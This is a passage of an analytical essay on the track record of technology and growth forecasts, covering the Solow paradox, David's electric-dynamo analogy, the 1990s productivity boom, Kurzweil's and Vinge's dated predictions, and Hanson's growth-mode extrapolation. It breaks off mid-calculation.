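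Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently. On the scale described in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still happen, 4 a wrong one and 5 an absurd one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of forecasts overall were accurate by this measure, compared with about 80% of those in computers and communication.

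The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst-rated were two entries on human hibernation, one on nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and one on cheap ground-based missile defence.

We can't judge Kahn and Wiener's skill from these percentages, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. Predicting that business would use computers widely took little foresight, since large firms were already using them. Many items were also worded vaguely enough for the judges to disagree. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, and they listed 25 further, less likely innovations separately, with odds between one to five and five to one. Five to one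 is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

Looking back at the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be*, the British economist John Kay (1998) argued that someone in 1966 who extended the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than actually happened. Only in electronics would that person have expected too little. Some of the forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Automated grocery stores, for example, were feasible by 1998, but people didn't want them.

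### Why computing power was easier to forecast than ability

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, treated progress in hardware and progress in machine intelligence as separate questions in a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. Shannon was almost certain that within a decade engineers would shrink circuits about as much as the transistor had already shrunk them. Laboratories were working on it, and they needed only better versions of an existing device. Most of the successful forecasts about computers and communication also relied on improving existing technology. But Shannon said that a computer can imitate a process only if someone can describe it exactly, and that nobody could do so for judgement, insight or pattern recognition. He said a machine that worked with patterns and vague similarities might need a different design and "very penetrating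 insights", and nobody can schedule such insights.

Chess shows why faster machines didn't simply become abler ones. A program that looks $d$ moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, has to examine about $b^d$ positions, where $b$ is the number of moves it considers at each step. If the computer becomes $s$ times as fast, it can look further ahead by

$$\Delta d = \frac{\ln s}{\ln b}$$

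A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. If a program examines all of them ($b = 35$), a computer a million times as fast can search fewer than four moves further ahead. Deep Blue reduced $b$ to four or five by ignoring most moves, and at $b = 4.5$ the same speedup adds about nine moves. For any fixed $b$, exponential growth in speed adds only a constant number of moves each year. In 1957 nobody knew how many moves ahead a champion program would have to search, or how many moves it could safely ignore.

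Chess knowledge also mattered. Deep Blue's speed doubled between its 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov. By this formula, that is worth about half a move, but the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to knowledge, such as a larger library of openings and a better ability to identify which features matter in each kind of position. They added that programmers can't supply by hand all the patterns that complex tasks in general require, so machines have to learn them.

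The early optimists assumed that programs which worked on simple problems would soon work on hard ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this assumption in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961, Minsky had said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. A 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times as fast, but nobody knew how to program it to have that kind of intelligence.

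A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's capacity. This method estimates when hardware will match the brain's capacity, but human-level AI also depends on when someone learns how to use that hardware.

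## Computers and the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004

Engineers made computers as cheap as Shannon's reasoning implied. By 1998 a unit of computing power cost less than a two-thousandth of what it had in the early 1950s, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998). But American productivity growth fell while computers spread. Triplett reports that labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% a year afterwards, while growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% to 0.2% a year.

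In July 1987, the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book on American manufacturing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was contrasting the technological revolution that everyone felt with the slower productivity growth that came with it. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

### Small, badly measured or late

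One explanation is that firms owned too few computers to matter. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that from 1987 to 1993 the stock of hardware grew by about 17% a year and that of software by 15%, while they earned 0.9% and 0.7% of national income. Weighted by those shares, as in the formula for TFP, they added

$$0.009 \times 17 + 0.007 \times 15 \approx 0.26$$

percentage points a year to output growth. Even if computers earned unusually high returns, their share was too small to add much more. This explains why computers had not raised growth a lot, but it doesn't explain why TFP growth had collapsed, as the economic historian David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, objected.

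Another explanation is that output was measured badly. The economist Zvi Griliches noted that more than 70% of private computer investment went to trade, finance, insurance, property and other services, whose output is hard to measure. A cash machine, for example, saves customers time, but banks typically didn't charge for it, so the time saved didn't count as output. Triplett thought such errors probably hid some of the benefit of computers. But they could explain the slowdown only if they had grown after 1973, or if the badly measured industries had expanded enough, and he found little evidence of either. The slowdown was also abrupt, whereas measurement error should have grown gradually.

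Triplett was just as sceptical of people who inferred faster progress from the large number of new products. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the second period than in the first, but the growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3.5%.

The third common explanation was that the benefits would come late, and it was the only one that implied a future acceleration.

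### Why electric motors took forty years

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared computers with electric motors to argue that computers would take time to raise productivity. In a factory that ran on steam or water, one large source of power turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the end of that decade electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing.

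Factory owners at first used electricity to run the old system. In a "group drive", one motor turned a shorter shaft that powered a group of machines. Owners often added these motors to their existing equipment, so they paid for more capital but kept the same building and way of working.

The larger gains came with the "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes what this made possible. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could build light, single-storey factories. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the plant faster and without backtracking. They could also change one department without stopping the whole factory. Electricity saved energy too, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considered the extra output from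 the same labour and capital more important.

A firm usually needed a new factory to get these gains. Replacing one that still worked was unprofitable, especially while electricity was expensive. Utilities cut their rates substantially in real terms only around 1914 to 1917, and high investment in the 1920s then gave many firms the chance to build. Electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from about 5% in 1899 to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

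David also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology raises TFP growth most only after it has passed 50% adoption. In a simple version, rebuilt factories need a fraction $\theta$ less labour and capital for each unit of output, and they produce a share $s$ of all output. Each unit of output then takes $1-\theta s$ units of input on average, so TFP grows at the rate

$$g_A = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta s}\,\frac{ds}{dt}$$

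If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, it starts slowly and is fastest at 50%. With a saving of 30%, TFP growth in this model peaks when $s$ is about 54%. It then falls as fewer factories are left to change over, and reaches zero once they all have, leaving productivity permanently 43% higher.

### What the electric motor implied for computers

David compared an observer disappointed by computers in 1990 with one looking for the effects of electricity in 1900, when American factories were still about two decades from 50% electrification. If computers followed the same timetable, their productivity surge would begin around 2010.

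David's 2000 paper used a different measure, the share of computers in the services that firms get from all their equipment. That share rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 13.8% in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992, and he extrapolated it to just under 38% in 1997. At the same pace, it would pass 50% in about 1999. The two measures give dates more than ten years apart, so the comparison supports a forecast of delay but doesn't show how long the delay would last. David warned against inferring a timetable from it. He said that nothing guaranteed a surge, and that the path of computers depended on decisions people had yet to make.

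Triplett rejected the comparison with electricity because computers had become cheap so much faster. Water-powered mills stayed in use long after electricity arrived, whereas computers soon replaced mechanical calculators. He added that firms adopt the most valuable uses of computers first, so each further fall in price leads to uses that are worth less. David replied that electricity did get cheaper quickly after a slow start, by about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, and that the pace of change depends on how hard it is to reorganise work. His reply addresses the timing but not Triplett's point about the declining value of new uses.

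The electric motor also explains only part of the American productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages in industry, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this gave employers a reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff, just as the new factories made both more worthwhile. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general productivity boost from electrification, with gains that varied widely between countries. The American surge may therefore be a poor guide to what a new technology does by itself.

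### Nine fast years

Productivity growth picked up sooner than the 1990 comparison suggested. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American labour productivity outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3% from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5% again from 2005 to 2019. The first figure is higher than the 1.1% that Triplett reported, partly because in 1999 statisticians began counting software as investment. The earlier statistics had therefore left out some of the growth that Solow could not find, though the slowdown after 1973 remains in the revised data.

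Growth accounting separates two ways in which information technology (IT) can raise labour productivity. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills,

$$g_Y - g_L = s_I(g_I - g_L) + s_O(g_O - g_L) + w_M a_M + w_R a_R$$

The left side is the growth of output per hour. On the right, the first term is the effect of using IT, where $s_I$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, software and communication equipment, and $g_I$ is the growth of that equipment. The second term is the effect of using all other capital. The third is the effect of making IT, where $a_M$ is TFP growth among the makers of computers and chips, and $w_M$ is the size of their industry relative to total output. The last term covers TFP growth in the rest of the economy. For example, the first term rises when a bank buys more computers, and the third rises when a chipmaker gets more circuits from the same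 factory.

*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), by the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, applied this method to the rise in productivity growth of about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of the rise to IT. Nearly half of the total rise came from using the technology and about a quarter from making it. They had earlier found that computers added little to growth. The same framework gave a different result with new data because firms were now buying far more IT equipment, whose prices had begun falling faster after chipmakers shortened the time between generations of chips from three years to two.

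*A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008) covered a longer period. The table gives its rounded results for the private sector in percentage points a year.

| Period | Growth of output per hour | From using IT | From making IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
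| 2000–2006 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Productivity growth rose by 1.2 percentage points after 1995. Using IT contributed 0.6 points of that increase and producing IT contributed 0.3, so IT accounts for about three quarters of the acceleration to 2000. After 2000 its contribution fell by more than a third, but productivity kept growing almost as fast. Firms may have spent the early 2000s learning to use the technology they had bought in the 1990s, which is the idea behind the productivity J-curve. They also cut many jobs after the 2001 recession, which raises output per hour for a while without any new technology. The accounting can't separate these explanations because both appear under "everything else".

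Growth accounting also assumes that each type of capital earns a normal return, and it doesn't show what would have happened without computers. Comparing industries is a useful check. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, by the economist Kevin Stiroh, found that productivity growth rose more in industries that had invested heavily in IT. This is consistent with computers causing much of the boom, although well-run industries may have been more likely to buy them.

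The boom raised productivity growth by about one and a half percentage points for nine years, which left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The economy kept this large gain. Growth of 3% a year was faster than in the two slow decades before the boom, but not much faster than the post-war rate from 1948 to 1973, mostly before firms had many computers. Nor did growth change as it had in the Industrial Revolution.

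### Forecasts from inside the boom

In July 1996 Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that Americans were living through "one of those rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events". Some observers went further and predicted that computers would end the business cycle and bring uninterrupted prosperity, according to *Computers and Productivity in the Information Economy*. That prediction failed when a recession began in March 2001.

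The most detailed of the optimistic forecasts was "The Long Boom", which the futurist Peter Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden published in *Wired* in July 1997. They wrote it as a history of 1980 to 2020. In their account, personal computers and telecommunications start a boom that biotechnology, nanotechnology and clean energy then prolong. They thought growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years. They also gave dates for advances such as a gene therapy for cancer in about 2012 and people on Mars in 2020.

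To double every 12 years, an economy must grow 5.9% a year. At that rate, the world economy would have reached 3.6 times its 1997 size by 2019, but it only roughly doubled. Schwartz and Leyden wrote "eventually", so their forecast allowed for a slower start, but world growth never settled near 6% in those years. Gene therapies for some blood cancers reached the American market in 2017, and nobody has landed on Mars. They were right that the American boom would continue after 1997, but it lasted another seven years instead of 23.

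They called their story a scenario and listed ten things that could spoil it, including a worldwide plague and new technologies failing to bring the expected productivity gains. The list has proved more accurate than the story, but they gave no probabilities, so it doesn't show how likely they thought the boom was.

Economists made more modest forecasts. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected that American output would grow by about 3% a year over the next decade. It grew by less than 2%, mainly because two recessions reduced hours worked, so the error is weak evidence about computers. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel estimated that labour productivity could keep growing by 2 to 2¾% a year. Over the following ten years it averaged about 2%, the bottom of their range. Growth was very fast in 2003 and 2004 and much slower afterwards, so the forecast would look worse if measured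 from 2005.

By 2008 the boom had lasted long enough for a careful forecaster to expect similar growth to continue. In an article that year, Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of about 2.4% a year for the next decade, only moderately below the average since 1995. Actual growth from 2007 to 2016 was about 1.4%. A forecast that growth would return to its 1973 to 1995 average would have been almost exactly right, while a forecast that it would stay at its average since 1995 would have been even further off than theirs.

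They published this projection about three years after growth had slowed. Economists had also been late to notice the start of the boom. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove 2026), citing research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that labour productivity began to accelerate more than TFP around mid-1996 and that the full benefits of the internet appeared in the data several years later. In January 2000, David described the optimists among academic economists as still waiting to see whether the improvement was only temporary. A change in the trend takes several years to confirm, and this boom lasted only nine years.

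### Gordon's objection

Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon challenged the optimists in "Does the 'New Economy' Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?" (2000). He compared computers and the internet with late nineteenth-century inventions such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, which had transformed daily life and supported decades of fast productivity growth. He expected less from computers because their price had fallen so far that extra computing power had little additional value. He argued that people have limited time to spend at a screen, and that much of what they did on the internet replaced existing activities, such as ordering from a paper catalogue.

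Gordon also analyzed why productivity growth was about 1.35 percentage points higher in 1995–1999 than in 1972–1995. He attributed about 0.5 points of the increase to the business cycle, because firms get more out of their workers when demand is strong. He attributed the remaining 0.8 to faster progress in making durable goods, above all computers. He found no acceleration in the other 88% of the private economy.

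New data soon weakened this statistical argument. If the business cycle had caused much of the boom, productivity growth should have fallen during and after the 2001 recession, but it rose. Later industry data also showed large gains in retailing, wholesaling and finance, though Gordon had argued that the gains were confined to another sector. In 2003 he published an article on "exploding" productivity growth, which he attributed partly to severe cost-cutting and partly to delayed benefits from earlier IT investment.

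His broader forecast held up much better. Productivity growth fell back after about a decade, whereas the great inventions had supported it for about half a century. In 2014 John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that the slowdown had begun before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis was not the original cause. He also found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made IT or used it heavily. This suggests that the gains from the first wave of reorganisation had run out, as in the simple model of adoption.

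Computers kept improving after 2004, however, and smartphones and cloud computing spread to most of the economy. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, defines a general-purpose technology as one whose boost to productivity growth doesn't fade in the usual way, because the technology keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Computing seems to meet that definition, but productivity growth still halved. Either the later inventions were worth less, as Gordon and Triplett expected, or firms had not yet reorganised around them, as David would have argued. By 2019 the second explanation required a delay of fifteen years, and nobody who relied on it had said in advance how long a delay would count against it.

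## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his dated predictions

Gordon expected the gains from computers to fade, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built reading machines for the blind and speech recognition software, thought the boom of the 1990s was the start of a continuing rise in the growth rate. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and he set out the general argument in a 2001 essay.

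### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces better tools for the next. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that use the previous generation. He thought the growth rate would itself increase, because people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful. He traced this pattern back to the origin of life, saying that the first steps of evolution took billions of years and the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. By the year 1000, a "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of method, took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

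Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at the rate it ends with, the years from 2000 to 2010 contain 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, the next ten contain 40, and the whole century contains

$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024) = 20{,}460$$

This is probably how he reached his figure of about 20,000 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the total is about 14,800 years. The same two methods give 20 and 14 years of progress for the twentieth century. Kurzweil gave 25 in the essay and 20 in a later article, *Reinventing humanity*.

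These corrections matter less than the fact that steady growth is enough to produce 20,000 years of progress, or Morris's 5,000 points. Doubling every ten years is steady growth of 7.2% a year, and the amount added each year also doubles every ten years. By the same accounting, an economy growing by a steady 2% a year goes through about 315 years of progress in a century. The ten-year doubling time is also hard to check, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in general.

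Kurzweil did forecast acceleration in the economy. He expected its underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade, which has not happened. He cited American labour productivity, which had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994, by 2.4% a year after that, and at an annual rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He thought the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year. If 3.5% had doubled every decade from 2001, growth would have reached 7% in 2011 and about 20% by 2026. American output has instead grown by about 2% a year.

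Kurzweil also expected recessions to become shallow and short. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that his 1999 book forecast continuous growth for the American economy and stock market through 2019. A recession began two months after he published the essay, and the one that started in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

### What happened to the price of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is about computing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy, after inflation, for 49 well-known machines from the whole twentieth century. His line curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart, which is the sign of a real acceleration. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

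$$\log_{10} P = 6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} - 11$$

Here $P$ is calculations per second per $1,000 and $y$ is the year. The formula describes double exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, here by a factor of 3.4 each century. The doubling time in the formula falls from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 years in 2023.

He explained the curve with a small model. Let $V$ be computing per dollar, $W$ the knowledge of how to build computers, and $N$ the money spent on computing:

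$$V = C_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 N V$$

The growth rate of $V$ is then $C_1 C_2 N$, which is constant if spending is constant and rises exponentially if spending does. Kurzweil solved these equations incorrectly, so the growth rate in his printed solution rises only by a fixed amount each year. But the equations do imply double exponential growth.

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that the chip company Nvidia began selling in October 2022, cost about $950 in 2001 prices. It does about $8 \times 10^{13}$ ordinary calculations per second, 240 times fewer than the forecast. It can do about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ per second of the least precise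 calculations that neural networks can use, 15 times fewer than the forecast.

The formula gives $2.5 \times 10^9$ for the year 2000. From that figure to the Nvidia card's, computing per dollar doubled every 1.5 years by the strict count and every 1.2 years by the generous one. Growth continued exponentially rather than double exponentially, since even by the generous count the growth rate has not risen since 2000, although the world now spends far more on computing.

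He came closer with supercomputers. He had forecast one with the capacity of a brain for 2009, and IBM's Sequoia got there in 2012.

### S-curves, milestones and harder research

Exponential growth in any single technology eventually ends. Performance typically follows an S-curve, as the adoption of electric motors did, and levels off near some limit. Kurzweil accepted this, and predicted that Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on flat chips, would end by 2019. But he argued that when one technology nears its limit, researchers develop another. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

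Those four changes are decent evidence that computing would keep improving, but weak evidence about medicine or transport. In 2001 Kurzweil applied his law to all technology. By 2010, when he reviewed his record in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he had restricted it to information technologies. He now counted medicine among these because researchers had read the human genome. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it no longer supports a forecast of 20,000 years of progress in general.

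Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, objected to how Kurzweil used historical milestones, because the pattern depends on who picks them. In 2002 Modis had fitted an S-curve to thirteen lists of milestones and concluded that the rate of change was already at its peak. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, many of them collected by Modis, and pointing out that they all show acceleration.

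However, the people who made the lists may all remember recent events better. Suppose someone lists ten important events from the last ten years, ten from the 90 years before that, and ten from the 900 years before that. The gaps between events shrink towards the present. A chart made this way in 1900 would show the same acceleration, steepest in 1900.

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves responded to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045, arguing that research gets harder as it advances. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that developers could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or creating an equivalent from scratch. But The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the brain's structure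 is becoming harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, a problem they called the "complexity brake".

Kurzweil's model does not assume that advances get harder as knowledge accumulates. If each advance instead takes more work in proportion to what engineers already know, the growth rate of knowledge is $C_1 C_2 N / W$, which falls as knowledge accumulates unless spending keeps up. If spending grows exponentially, knowledge ends up growing at the same constant rate as spending. This version fits the steady growth since 2000 better than Kurzweil's.

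Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be so complicated, because the genome that specifies it is small. In the 2001 essay he estimated that the genome holds about 100 million bytes once repetition is removed, about the size of Microsoft Word. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and instructions for growing a brain don't explain how it thinks.

AI developers eventually avoided the complexity brake by training large neural networks on text, an approach closest to Allen's third route. They built systems that can converse without first gaining a detailed understanding of the brain. Kurzweil considered copying the brain's design the most compelling route, and expected tiny robots to scan it from inside by about 2030. But his prediction in the essay that computers would be able to read by the second decade of the century, and could then read all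 of the world's literature, has held up very well.

### Why Kurzweil scored 86% and others about half that

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong divided the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. Of the ratings from the nine people who volunteered directly, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%.

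Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for the same year. He scored 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", or 86% in total. Earlier in 2010 he had counted 108 predictions and scored 102 (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

Late predictions explain little of the gap. Kurzweil rated 12 predictions "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, and without them his score would still be 78%. Most of the gap comes from how generously he interpreted his own words. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk. He also counted each processor core as a computer, so he expected processors with several cores to raise the number.

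Kurzweil also marked himself correct for predicting that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. In his IEEE Spectrum critique, John Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would reach only 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015.

The volunteers could have been too strict, for instance because they didn't know about some products. Since the two groups differed by 12 percentage points, neither score is precise. But both are far below the 86% Kurzweil gave himself, and I'd trust either more than his.

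The 86% covers only Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, though people often quote it as though it covered everything he has predicted. *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis applying it to all the predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong repeated his exercise with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, whose ratings were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and about 50% false.

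Even this score includes some easy predictions. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement was, and the prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. They also had to ignore the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the pandemic temporarily made most teaching and most meetings remote, as Kurzweil had predicted, but for a reason unrelated to his argument.

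Some of Kurzweil's statements overlapped, so one mistaken expectation lowered his score several times. All the volunteers agreed that five statements were false, and all five were about virtual reality or realistic images of people who are somewhere else.

### Late predictions and wrong ones

A prediction that was false in 2019 may have been only a few years early. The table shows the status in late 2026 of five predictions that Kurzweil got wrong.

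| Predicted for 2019 | Late 2026 | Late or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly talk to computers instead of typing | Chatbots converse fluently by voice, but typing remains common | The ability came late; the change in habits hasn't happened |
| People begin to have artificial companions, teachers and lovers | Millions of people use companion chatbots | Late |
| Virtual reality with convincing touch all over the body is widely available | Headsets show convincing images, but touch is still crude | Wrong so far |
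| Three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes are a prevalent kind of circuit | Chips are still silicon, though stacked memory chips are common | Right about stacking, wrong about the material |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | About 79 in the United States | Wrong |

*Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) rejected his prediction that people would converse with simulated people, because the closest thing available was a video-game character that players answered by choosing from a few scripted replies. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, and spoken conversation followed in 2023. Being three or four years late is a small error for a forecast made twenty years ahead. His forecast for life expectancy was further off. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by only about two years since 1999, and at that pace it would take more than two centuries to reach 100.

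The delays in the table vary too much between fields to fit either of two rules that some of Kurzweil's readers have suggested. One is that his predictions come true ten years late, in which case most of those for 2019 would come true by 2029. The other is that they take twice as long as he expected, which would move that date to 2039. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had noticed by 2020 that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology. This makes sense, since a company can copy a working program to millions of users within days, whereas a treatment for ageing, once discovered, would still need years of trials.

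### Vinge's thirty years

Six years before Kurzweil's book, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Like Good, he expected such an intelligence to create still more intelligent successors in less and less time. He called this the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future would no longer apply.

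Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from computers, from large networks and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the brain. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

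Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful machines, but none that ever "woke up". Part of this happened, since the speed of individual processor cores almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s. But manufacturers put more cores on each chip, and computing per dollar kept growing.

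Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023 without superhuman intelligence. AI systems now outperform people at many tasks, but none clearly does so at everything people can do. His forecast is therefore more than three years late, a small error over thirty years, and his outer limit of 2030 hasn't passed.

### The dates still ahead

Kurzweil's next important date is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against him, with $20,000 at stake. Kurzweil later wrote that if a computer passed in 2033 instead, he would lose the bet but his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". A pass in 2033 would be much closer to his date than to the centuries, or never, that he thought Kapor's side expected, but it would not make the 2029 forecast a success.

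That forecast looks much stronger than it did when Allen and Greaves criticised him. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 73% of the time they picked GPT-4.5 as the human. The test in the bet is much harder because it requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more opportunity to find a weakness.

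In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would occur in 2045, and he repeated that date in 2024. He based it on a calculation about hardware. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined, so a trillion dollars a year would buy a billion times as much.

At the growth rates since 2000, $1,000 would not buy that much computing until sometime between about 2067 and 2085. Machines could still surpass people by 2045 if they need much less computing than Kurzweil assumed, or if AI speeds up its own development. His date would then be right, but mostly for reasons other than his calculation.

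## Extrapolating the next growth rate from thousands of years of output

Kurzweil derived his date for the Singularity from the price of computing. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead extrapolated from thousands of years of world output. Hanson models that history as a series of steady growth rates with sudden jumps to faster ones, while Roodman models it as a hyperbolic curve with random variation.

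### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, last revised December 2000) divides two million years of output into growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. Hanson's data came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had combined old population estimates with a rule that links income to population growth. Hanson replaced the figures for the earliest dates with newer estimates, such as 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE, which gave him 54 data points.

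He joined the modes with the formula

$$Y = \left(X_1^a + X_2^a\right)^{1/a}$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the contributions of an old and a new mode, each growing exponentially, and $a$ determines how abruptly one takes over from the other. If $a$ is large, output follows whichever contribution is larger, so the growth rate jumps. If $a$ is close to zero, the growth rate moves slowly from the old value to the new one. The best fit has $a = 2.4$ for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. To explain the difference, Hanson argues that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

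He also included the growth of animal brains as a forerunner, since the largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

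The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would take growth of 11.6% a year, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. In Hanson's fit, industry overtakes farming only in 2020, and growth is still rising slowly towards this full industrial rate. By his formula, output should have risen about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but by Roodman's figures it only doubled. De Long's series includes an extra allowance for better goods, and applying it to Roodman's figures would raise the increase to about 2.3-fold. Growth has therefore fallen short of the fit even before any new mode arrives.

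### From 6.3 years to two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next speedup would resemble an earlier one. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days, and dividing it by the three speedups gives

$$\frac{2300}{246} \approx 9, \qquad \frac{2300}{152} \approx 15, \qquad \frac{2300}{144} \approx 16$$

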